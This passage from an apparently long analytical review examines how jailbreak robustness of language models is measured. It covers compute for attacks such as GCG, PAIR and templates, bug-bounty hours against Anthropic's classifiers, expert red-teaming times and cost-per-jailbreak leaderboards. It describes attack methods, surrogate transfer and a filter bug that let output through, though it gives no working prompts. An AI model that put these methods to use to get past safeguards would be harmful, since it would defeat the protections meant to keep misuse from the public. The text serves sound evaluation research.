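These formulas leave out the computation the target uses to process the prompt before it responds, which Boreiko and colleagues do count. The omission matters most for long templates.

### Risk-compute curves

A risk-compute curve shows how the success rate grows with computation. For each limit on the number of steps, from one to ten, Ehghaghi and colleagues plot two quantities:

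horizontal axis: average FLOPs per request, stopping at the first success

vertical axis: share of requests that succeed within the limit

Suppose each step uses 12 TFLOPs, half of the requests succeed on the first step, and another 30% succeed on the second. With a limit of one step, the point is at an average of 12 TFLOPs per request and a 50% success rate. With a limit of two, half of the requests need the second step, so the point is at 18 TFLOPs and 80%.

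Compute to 50% risk is the average computation at the lowest limit where at least half of the requests succeed, which is 12 TFLOPs in this example. If an attack doesn't reach 50% within ten steps, the paper reports the value as infinite, but the observation is censored, since the attack might reach 50% with more steps. Ten steps of GCG test 1,280 candidates, while the usual version of the attack makes about 256,000 queries.

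The other summary, average efficiency, is the area under the curve divided by the total computation. This definition gives a unitless average success rate between 0 and 1. But the paper's tables list average efficiency as risk per TFLOP, so the published values must come from a different formula, perhaps one that divides by computation a second time.

The study tested ten open-weight models on 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, repeating each test with ten random seeds. The table shows the HarmBench results for the nine models the researchers attacked directly. Each entry gives the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs, followed by the ASR after ten steps.

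| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
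| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

On a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, even the largest total in the table takes only about five seconds, too little to deter an attacker. The figures are useful only for comparing one model or attack with another.

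### Checking the totals

The judge's 32 TFLOPs per step can't be right. Every trial needs at least one judgement, so no average total can be lower than the compute for one judgement. Even at 1,800 tokens, the lower end of the stated range, one judgement would use 28.8 TFLOPs, and ten of the 24 finite totals in the table are below that.

The paper's appendix suggests that the stated lengths of 1,800 to 2,200 are counts of characters, not tokens. The program cuts the request to 1,000 characters and the response to 1,500 before the judge sees them. In English, 2,000 characters make about 500 tokens, and the judge would use 8 TFLOPs to process that many. A template step against the smallest model would then use 8.25 TFLOPs in total, very close to the reported 8.2. With this correction, one step against an 8-billion-parameter target uses about 12 TFLOPs for templates, 19 for PAIR and 222 for GCG.

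The reported GCG total for the Tulu 3 base model still doesn't fit. It is 59.3 TFLOPs, but testing 128 candidates on an 8-billion-parameter model should take at least 160 TFLOPs per step. The published procedure sends the first prompt before changing it, so an attack can succeed before any search. If the researchers counted the search's compute only when it ran, these immediate successes would lower the average. The corrected compute figures per step are therefore good enough for rough comparisons, but not for exact ones.

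### Larger models and later training stages

The compute needed to reach 50% risk rises 20-fold from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model under GCG, but 2.8-fold under templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model gives strong protection against attacks that use a lot of compute but little against those that use less. The compute used per step suggests a more mundane explanation for most of this difference.

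| | 0.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG: estimated TFLOPs per step | 21 | 195 |
| GCG: reported total ÷ step cost | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Templates: estimated TFLOPs per step | 8.25 | 11.5 |
| Templates: reported total ÷ step cost | 1.0 | 2.0 |

By this estimate, both attacks needed about twice as many steps on the larger model. The rest of the increase in compute comes from running a model 14 times the size. GCG runs the target so often that its compute per step grows almost in proportion to the target's size. Most of the compute in a template step is the judge's 8 TFLOPs, which are the same for any target. Without the judge, total compute would rise about 28-fold under both attacks. The success rates after ten steps are better evidence that size protects against GCG in particular, since they fall from 99% to 73% under GCG and only to 94% under templates.

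A longer GCG search might narrow that difference. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) found that attack success rises smoothly as attackers use more computation, even against models trained to resist attacks. Attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did at every model size studied, though the trends suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage as models with this training get larger.

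The four Tulu 3 models all have 8 billion parameters, so an attempt uses about the same compute on each, and differences in the totals reflect how many attempts the attacks needed. The base model has had no safety training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of better and worse responses. The last stage, RLVR, rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. SFT made the model much harder to attack, but the later stages reversed part of this gain. With templates, compute to 50% risk fell from 52.4 TFLOPs after SFT to 25.7 after RLVR, while the ASR after ten steps rose from 50% to 90%.

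The SFT figure is probably too low. Its average ASR was 50%, so some of the ten runs must have ended below that. The reported average must leave those runs out, because their infinite values would have made it infinite. The true decline after SFT may be larger. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the later training covers few attacks and may give refusals too little weight. They did not measure how often each version refuses harmless requests, so the SFT model may just refuse more requests of every kind.

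Safety training can also make a model harder to break with one attack but easier with another. Qwen3 4B SafeRL, a version of the model with extra safety training, took more compute to break with PAIR and templates, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used natural-language attacks, which look nothing like GCG's strings. For SafeRL, the compute needed with templates also varied about fivefold between categories of harm. The average over categories could therefore be high even if the most important category takes little compute to attack.

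In every row except the SFT model's, templates needed the least computation to reach 50%, and GCG needed the most or never reached it. On the SFT model, only templates reached 50%. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) also compared attacks by FLOPs in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, and likewise found attacks that rewrite prompts more efficient than optimization. They describe success with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Beyond some point, extra computation would then gain the attacker almost nothing, whereas under the power law for best-of-N it always gains a little more.

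### Ready-made and transferred attacks

Templates appear to need little compute partly because the count starts after someone has written them. Boreiko and colleagues point out that an attacker who looks up a finished jailbreak in a table would be counted as using zero FLOPs. PRS and AutoDAN also start from ready-made text, so their totals are too low. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice because providers will probably patch known templates. But eight old templates still succeeded on 90% of requests to the final version of Tulu 3, which suggests that developers of open-weight models do not always patch them.

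As with target calls, an evaluator can spread the cost of the search over the requests it serves:

FLOPs per request = search FLOPs ÷ number of requests + FLOPs per use

A GCG search with 256,000 passes over a 100-token prompt takes about 4.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs (410,000 TFLOPs) on an 8-billion-parameter model. If the resulting jailbreak works on only one request, that request accounts for all the compute. If it works on 1,000, the compute per request falls to 410 TFLOPs, and publishing the jailbreak could lower it further. If a patch blocks it after ten uses, the compute per request would be 41,000 TFLOPs. The figure therefore depends on how widely a jailbreak works and how long it lasts, and neither is known when the search ends.

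Attackers can also search on a smaller model, called a surrogate, and use the result on the real target. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with GCG, using Qwen2.5 0.5B as the surrogate for Qwen3 8B. By the formulas above, each step takes about 25 TFLOPs on the surrogate, compared with 222 on the target. But after ten steps the attack had succeeded on only 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests, and the success rate had levelled off. The paper's description of the experiment gives a different surrogate, Tulu 3 8B DPO, which has 16 times as many parameters and would have saved almost no compute. The smaller model is probably the right one, since it appears consistently in the results and tables.

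Other attacks transfer better. The survey *SoK* (2026) created jailbreaks on four source models and tried them on three others, where the best attack succeeded about 43% of the time on average. Some attacks, including PAIR, succeeded more often on the new targets than on the source models. The survey suggests that this happens when the source model is better defended than the target. An attacker may therefore run one difficult search and then break several weaker models with almost no extra computation, whereas testing each weaker model separately would count a full search every time.

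### One axis or several

Ehghaghi and colleagues give three reasons for measuring all of an attack's computation in FLOPs. FLOPs do not depend on the hardware, evaluators can use them to add up gradients, attacker calls and target calls, and multiplying them by a suitable factor gives energy, time or money.

He and colleagues object that these resources are not interchangeable. Two attacks that use the same number of FLOPs may make very different numbers of monitored calls. Suppose one attack sends ten templates to an 8-billion-parameter target, and another runs ten GCG steps on the 0.5B surrogate and then sends the target one prompt. Excluding the judge, the templates use 40 TFLOPs and the surrogate attack uses about 135, but the templates give the provider ten chances to notice the attack instead of one.

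The choice of unit can also change which attack is best. Biroli considers an attacker who can either send new variations of a prompt or request several responses to the same one. If every response counts the same, the attacker should always send a new variation. But a model can store the computation from reading a prompt and reuse it for the next response, which saves FLOPs. Under Biroli's fitted model, the best number of responses per prompt is about four if reading a prompt takes as much computation as writing one response, and about nine if it takes four times as much. An attacker who minimises FLOPs would therefore make more target calls than one who minimises calls. Boreiko and colleagues calculated their totals without this kind of reuse, so the totals may overstate the computation an efficient attacker would need.

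The computation is also hard to estimate for commercial models, because companies rarely disclose how many parameters their models have, and many large models use only some of them for each token. If a target could have anywhere from 100 billion to 1 trillion active parameters, a 250-token response could take from 50 to 500 TFLOPs. The provider also runs this computation on its own machines, while the attacker pays a price per token that is not necessarily proportional to the FLOPs used.

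A single conversion factor works reasonably well when the attacker runs every model on the same hardware, though it is still approximate because a processor can test many candidates at once but must generate a response one token at a time. When someone else runs the target, the attacker faces at least two separate limits, one on their own computation and one on access to the target. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting target calls, prompt-writing calls, judge calls, candidate tests and gradients separately, along with response lengths. Evaluators can still calculate total FLOPs from these counts, but readers can't recover the counts from the total.

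### Stronger and weaker attacker models

The formula for PAIR includes the attacker model's size but not how good it is at finding jailbreaks. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 70-billion-parameter one raises the computation per step against an 8-billion-parameter target from 19 to 82 TFLOPs. The larger attacker reduces total computation only if it cuts the number of steps by more than a factor of 4.3, though any cut in steps means fewer calls to the target.

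In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much the attacker's ability matters. They fine-tuned 22 open-weight models to stop them refusing to help with attacks, then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and the researchers kept the best result from four attacks, including PAIR and TAP. They measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

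For a given target, success depended on the difference between the two models' scores after a transformation called the logit:

logit(p) = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

The two constants describe the median trend across the targets, excluding four early Llama models. When attacker and target have the same score, the bracket is zero and the predicted ASR is 31%. Each one-unit increase in the bracket multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6.

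Panfilov and colleagues used this formula to predict how a human attacker would fare against future models, assuming the person would score 89.8%. It gives an ASR of 64% against a target that scores 80%, 30% against one that scores 90%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. An attacker who upgrades to a model as capable as each new target would keep an ASR of 31%. For a system already in use, the risk grows whenever a better attacker model becomes available, so an old test result can understate the risk even if the system hasn't changed.

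The forecast for humans is much less certain than the results for models. The researchers tested no human attackers, and people can reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request, which these automated attacks don't do. The forecast is also very sensitive to small differences in score near the top of the scale. Raising the target's score from 95% to 99% lowers the predicted ASR from 11% to 0.7%, and a few faulty test questions could account for much of that difference.

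General ability is also only a rough guide to how well a model resists attacks. The four early Llama models were far harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Later Llama models did not have this advantage.

Tests from 2026 suggest that a weak attacker model can do better than the median trend implies. In He and colleagues' 20-call tests on three commercial models, TAP's attacker model had only 7 billion parameters. If we assume, for illustration, that the attacker would score 50% on MMLU-Pro and the targets 87%, the formula predicts an ASR of about 2%. TAP's measured success rates ranged from 12% on Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50% on GPT-5. This comparison is rough because the requests and judges differed between the studies, and Panfilov and colleagues gave every target an extra safety instruction. But the fourfold difference between GPT-5 and Gemini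 probably reflects their safeguards more than their general ability.

The design of the attack also mattered. With the same attacker model and the same limit on calls, ReCode reached 85% on GPT-5, 46% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Panfilov and colleagues had also found that better attacks work across larger gaps in ability. An attacker can therefore improve by adopting a better method, without a more capable model.

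*Red-TTT* (2026) also improves the attacker model, by continuing to train it during the attack on each request. With 120 samples per request, this raised the average ASR from 55.9% to 72.4%. Both attackers drew the same number of samples, but the one that kept training used more computation because training adds backward passes. For a 7-billion-parameter attacker that processes 500 tokens per sample and trains on all of them, each sample against an 8-billion-parameter target would take 33 TFLOPs, compared with 19 without training. With the same total FLOPs, the attacker without training could draw about 208 samples, which might close part of the gap in ASR.

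## Measuring human effort in bug bounties and expert red teaming

Skilled people still find attacks that automated searches miss, so developers also measure robustness in hours of human work. Published figures range from ten minutes to several thousand hours, partly because they measure different things. Some are the total time that everyone in a crowd spent, including people who never succeeded. Others are the time to the first success, which can include the whole crowd's hours up to that point or only the successful person's. Still others are the time that one expert or a small team needed to produce a working jailbreak.

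Suppose 100 people each attack a model for 30 hours and one of them succeeds at the end. The group has spent 3,000 hours and the successful person 30. An outside expert might have needed five. A journalist could report any of these figures as the time it took to break the model.

An expert red team can record its own hours. In a bug bounty, where a company pays outsiders to report flaws, people work on their own schedule, so the company has to ask them how long they spent or estimate the time from their query logs.

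### Estimating a crowd's hours

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty that Anthropic ran on a prototype defense, which adds filters that check prompts and responses. Anthropic trained the filters on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, of whom 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one method that worked on all ten of its requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A response counted if it contained at least half the detail that a version of the model without safeguards would give.

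Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Of 113 reports, nine succeeded on more than six requests. When the researchers required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five.

That zero depends partly on what the researchers chose to count. One reported jailbreak seemed to work on all ten requests, but it relied on a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after a filter had flagged the response. The researchers excluded it because the filter itself had worked, though that distinction would not matter to an attacker. On the other hand, many of the high-scoring responses mentioned the right topics without giving usable help. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have deployed it in that form.

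To estimate the hours, Sharma and colleagues divided time into short intervals and counted those in which a participant sent at least one query:

estimated hours = number of active intervals × length of one interval

The estimated hours depend heavily on the interval length. If someone sends queries at 10:02, 10:20 and 11:40, counting the half-hour intervals that contain a query gives one hour of work, while counting five-minute intervals gives 15 minutes. The researchers asked participants how long they had worked and chose the interval length that best matched 69 replies. The resulting estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The widely quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" is close to the bottom of that range. The estimate could still be too high, because people may overstate their hours.

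### The public challenge and the later systems

Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 queries. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four individuals or teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal. It called another borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method to some of the questions. The company paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

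The figure of 339 is also the number of people who passed the first level, so it may leave out those who didn't. Unlike real attackers, participants had the advantage of an automated grader that showed at once whether a response was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them after spotting an attack.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report bounties on four systems, each with eight requests. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight requests with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Their main measure, the vulnerability discovery rate, is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries.

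| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The production system, which Anthropic built for everyday use, had the lowest rate and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Its bounty took an estimated 1,736 hours. Its minimum discovery time, the shortest time anyone needed to find a high-risk vulnerability, was 30 hours, the longest among the four systems.

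Both measures are weaker evidence than they look, because the production system's results are based on a single discovery. At the two-stage filter's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding no more than one. At the oldest system's rate, that chance would still be about 12%. These counts can't establish that the production system is the most robust of the four, although it may well be.

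The minimum discovery time also tends to fall as people find more vulnerabilities. The five vulnerabilities in the two-stage filter took an average of 33 hours to find. If discoveries occur at a constant rate, so that discovery times are exponentially distributed, the shortest of five would average about 33 ÷ 5 = 6.6 hours. The production system had only one discovery, so its minimum and average are both 30 hours, slightly below the two-stage filter's average. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the discovery rate because the time measures depend more on how much testing a system received.

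Dividing by queries has its own drawback, since a person who thinks for an hour and sends one query counts far less than a program that sends hundreds. In the production system's bounty, participants averaged about 9.5 queries in each active five-minute interval. Few people can write prompts and read responses that fast, so some participants probably automated part of the work. Between bounties, the researchers also replaced four of the eight requests, let participants see sample questions with marking criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. A change in the discovery rate could therefore reflect these changes as well as the filters.

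### What zero or one success implies

Suppose successes arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, no matter who is working or how long they have been at it. The chance of no success in T hours is then

e^(−λT)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when λT is about 3, so statisticians call the result the rule of three. It is the same rule that gave a limit of 3/M after M failed attempts on one request. For 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak:

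upper limit = 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001 per hour, or one per 1,000 hours

The limit is one per 1,600 hours using the best estimate of 4,720 hours. It ranges from one per 1,100 hours to one per 2,500 hours across the confidence interval for that estimate.

One universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours is an upper limit, and the true rate could be much lower. If the rate were right at the limit, someone who worked for 100 hours would have about a 10% chance of success. Lowering the limit to one per 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours without a success, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. If the researchers had counted the report that relied on the bug as a success, the limit for 3,000 hours would have risen to about one per 630 hours.

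The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak. A 95% interval for the rate of such jailbreaks runs from λT = 0.025, where the chance of at least one success is 2.5%, to λT = 5.57, where the chance of at most one is 2.5%. Dividing both limits by 3,700 hours gives the first row of the table. The other rows use looser definitions of success.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
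|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | 1 | one per 3,700 hours | one per 146,000 to one per 660 |
| Universal or borderline | 2 | one per 1,850 hours | one per 15,300 to one per 510 |
| Any method that passed all eight levels | 4 | one per 925 hours | one per 3,400 to one per 360 |

With one success, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 220 times the lower end. These results therefore don't show that the prototype, which nobody broke, was stronger than the version in the public challenge. If universal jailbreaks turned up on average once per 3,700 hours on both systems, there would still be a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours of testing the prototype.

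The same arithmetic gives the production system an upper limit of one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. This is looser than the prototype's limit, although Cunningham and colleagues consider the production system their most robust. Neither bounty found a universal jailbreak, so the limits differ only because the production system was tested for fewer hours.

### Why one hour is not as good as another

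These limits all assume that every hour has the same chance of success. Sharma and colleagues' participants ranged from newcomers to full-time bounty hunters, so their chances must have differed widely. Suppose only some of them had the skill to succeed, and they contributed 5% of the 3,000 hours. Then only 150 hours are relevant, and the upper limit for skilled participants is 3 ÷ 150, or one success per 50 hours. If they contributed 1%, the limit is one per 10 hours, and 3,000 hours without a success would not rule out an expert who could succeed in two working days.

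People also learn as they go. If a participant's chance of success in the next hour grows in proportion to the hours already spent, the expected number of successes from n people working h hours each is proportional to n × h². A crowd of 300 people working 10 hours each and a team of 30 working 100 hours each both spend 3,000 hours, but the team's expected number of successes would be ten times as high.

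Many bounty participants seem to have stopped too early to benefit from this kind of learning. Active participants averaged about 26 hours in the first bounty and about 11 in the public challenge. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests of the oldest system, the people who found the four universal jailbreaks reported spending an average of 27 hours. The one universal jailbreak against the single combined filter took 100 hours. Averages also don't show how uneven participation is, and in most volunteer projects a few people do much of the work.

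All four full passes in the public challenge came in the last two of its seven days, which also suggests that the rate was not constant. If the rate had been constant and participants had spread their hours evenly over the week, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Even if half of the hours fell in those two days, it would have been only 6%. Learning could explain the delay, as could the need to get through eight levels. Participants may also have shared ideas. One good hint can raise everybody's chances at once, and an evaluator learns little more from several successes based on the same idea than from one.

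Prize money could also have contributed. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 only on the third day, each for the first person to reach a goal. Such prizes give people a reason to hurry, but much less reason to continue once somebody has won. Participants also tend to pursue whatever the rules reward. In the first bounty, many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading method instead of bypassing the filters. Sharma and colleagues also note that participants were paid once their answers reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, and that they might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. Someone with a valuable jailbreak might also prefer not to report it.

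Testers who stop before succeeding produce censored observations. Suppose six testers have a limit of 40 hours each. Three succeed after 5, 9 and 22 hours, and the other three reach the limit. The average time among those who succeeded is 12 hours. Half of the group had succeeded by 22 hours. The group spent 156 hours in total, or 52 per success. The 12-hour average makes the system look easiest to break because it leaves out the failures, as do the average discovery times from the bounties.

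Suppose the three unsuccessful testers had quit after 10 hours because they were making no progress. The total would fall to 66 hours, or 22 per success, although the system would be no weaker than before. If the most skilled people left first, perhaps because they could earn more elsewhere, the hours per success would instead make the system look stronger than it is. Readers can't tell from the total hours which of these happened, but organisers could make that clearer by publishing each participant's hours, experience and outcome.

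### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the best-known figures for how long expert red teaming takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of the institute's red team, compares two kinds of request on one model. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, also gives a time. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a later round of work by the institute.

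| Model | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models | Biological misuse | About 10 minutes |
| Later of two models | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| A single model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same single model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours |

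UK AISI describes the first pair as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. But the ten minutes were enough only because the team found and applied an attack that someone else had already published. On the later model, the team had to develop a new one. If inventing the published attack had taken five hours, the time needed to invent an attack would have risen only from five hours to seven. The 40-fold figure is a fair measure of the change for someone who can look up known attacks, but a much weaker measure of how hard the two models were to break from scratch.

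Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for jailbreak severity scores these two kinds of effort separately. One score reflects how easily an attacker can obtain a technique, which can take anything from months of specialist work to finding a public post. Another reflects the effort and skill needed to turn a known technique into a working attack. On this scale, the ten minutes mostly measure how easy the first model's jailbreak was to obtain and use.

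Comparing kinds of request on one model is cleaner, since the model and the testers stay the same. Davies attributes the 30-fold difference in that comparison to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of biological topics. Times also varied between companies' latest models, from about 30 minutes to five hours. UK AISI warns that progress can look fast or slow depending on which models and topics an evaluator picks, and Davies calls time to a jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". Each entry in the table is effectively a single observation, so no one knows how much it would change with another expert or a second try.

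The six-hour attack on GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in multi-step tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version stopped the attack. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version of the safeguards than the one customers received.

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing GPT-5.6. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the filters had classified each prompt. An ordinary attacker would lack this access and would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before release, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

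Timm and colleagues' fixed combinations produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. Differences in access and model version may explain some of the contrast with the expert results, but experts who can adapt to what they see are a harder test than a fixed list.

More recent announcements offer little to compare with these times. Anthropic calls breaking its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that this was not a real jailbreak. The time to the first success could be a few days if the hacker is right, or still unknown if Anthropic is. OpenAI reports that Astra, a newer model than GPT-5.6, refused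 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on those tests, but no formula converts a refusal rate into hours of expert work.

### Why crowd hours and expert hours don't convert

The 3,000 hours of the first bounty are over 400 times the seven hours that UK AISI needed, but this ratio does not show how much harder one system was to break than the other. The 3,000 hours count every participant's effort, and none succeeded, while the seven hours cover one successful effort from start to finish. The criteria for success also differed. Sharma and colleagues required answers to all ten requests with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, whereas UK AISI looked for a high rate of compliance with its own requests. The models and filters differed as well.

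A figure of six expert hours also leaves out the experts' earlier work, much as a query count leaves out the work of writing a template. OpenAI notes that its outside red-teaming firms work with it over many launches and build up knowledge and techniques, so they don't start from scratch with each new model. UK AISI has attacked models from most leading companies for years, and it expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack.

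The two-stage filter provides the most direct evidence, because both groups attacked the same system. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. At the pace of the production system's bounty, that would have taken about 5,000 hours. By the rule of three, their rate of finding universal jailbreaks would then be below about one per 1,700 hours. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The limit may have been correct for the bounty participants, but it did not show what better-equipped experts could do.

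A fairer comparison would give several experts and several less experienced people the same system, requests, access and time limit, and then publish every result, including the failures. Even with two groups of ten, this would show the effect of skill more clearly than the existing totals do. But if each person worked for up to 40 hours, the test could take 800 hours of work for one version of one system, and the company might change its filters a month later.

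Machine time doesn't convert into human time at a fixed rate either. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best attack from that search got past the safeguards on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and further protections reduced that to zero, while UK AISI's experts were still finding universal jailbreaks. But automated search can sometimes replace expert hours with many queries, as in a session that The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes. Estimates of the expert hours an attack needs therefore go out of date quickly.

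## Turning attack effort into a dollar estimate

Queries, machine time and expert hours don't convert into one another at a fixed rate, but an attacker has to pay for all of them, so money can serve as a common unit. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, used it for the AI Security Leaderboard it launched in July 2026. The leaderboard is based on Timm and colleagues' tests of 1,000 random and 500 expert-chosen combinations of jailbreak techniques.

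A combination counted as a universal jailbreak only if it passed shorter tests on 8 and 24 requests and then succeeded on at least 75% of 72 requests in one of five harm categories.

| Model | Random successes (of 1,000) | Expert successes (of 500) | Cost of one random success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
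| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The researchers tested Gemini in the week of June 29, 2026 and the other three models two weeks later. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models, but it reports an attempt's chance of success rather than a price. In November 2026, that chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. Converting these figures to dollars would require knowing the price of an attempt and roughly how the chance of success varies between requests.

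### Average spending per success

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying back gives the total spending on random search:

Grok 4.5: 63 × $58 ≈ $3,650, or $3.65 per combination

Gemini 3.1 Pro: 18 × $278 ≈ $5,000, or $5.00 per combination

FAR.AI's results don't support the claim in its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack that works on Grok in every domain tested. A combination needed to be universal in only one category to count toward the 63, and none was universal for biology.

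At the same spending per combination, each success from the expert's combinations would cost about $5 on Grok and $11 on Gemini. The true figures must be higher, because more of the expert's combinations reached the longer tests. The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search also found. Across the ten model-category pairs for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the expert's combinations and the random ones had a rank correlation of 0.93.

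### A formula for the first success

Timm and colleagues point out that a real attacker may need only one universal jailbreak, so they also estimated the cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who works through the pool in random order. The attacker screens each combination on 8 requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than 4. The survivors go through a longer confirmation test, and the search ends when one passes. The estimated cost is a product of four terms:

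cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × near-duplicate factor

The price per attempt comes from the number of tokens used and the provider's prices. The next two terms are:

attempts per combination = 8 + (share that pass the screen) × (103 − 8)

combinations tried = size of the pool ÷ expected number that would pass both tests

The 103 is the length of the confirmation test, which reuses the 8 screening attempts. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and the pool has 1,000 combinations, of which 100 pass the screen and 20 of those pass confirmation. Before the last term, the calculation is:

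attempts per combination = 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5

combinations tried = 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50

cost = $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 = $43.75

An attacker who skipped the screen and ran the full test on every combination would pay $0.05 × 103 × 50 = $257.50. Screening saves so much because 8 attempts are enough to reject most bad combinations. A combination that works on 10% of requests passes the screen only about 0.5% of the time, while one that works on 75% passes 97% of the time.

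The 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the smallest number of requests that gives a test at least an 80% chance of accepting a combination that works on 85% of requests, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works on only 75%. That test needs a pass mark of about 85 successes out of 103. The formula instead uses 78 (75% of 103, rounded up), which a combination that works on exactly 75% of requests would reach nearly half the time.

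FAR.AI never ran this confirmation test, since it had only 72 requests per category. The test assumes a hypothetical attacker who wants statistical proof, and its cost depends heavily on how much proof the attacker wants. When Timm and colleagues varied the margin that the test must detect, its length ranged from 21 to 441 attempts, and the cost rose roughly in proportion. An attacker with only five questions could stop once a combination had produced answers to all five.

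### The correction for near-duplicates

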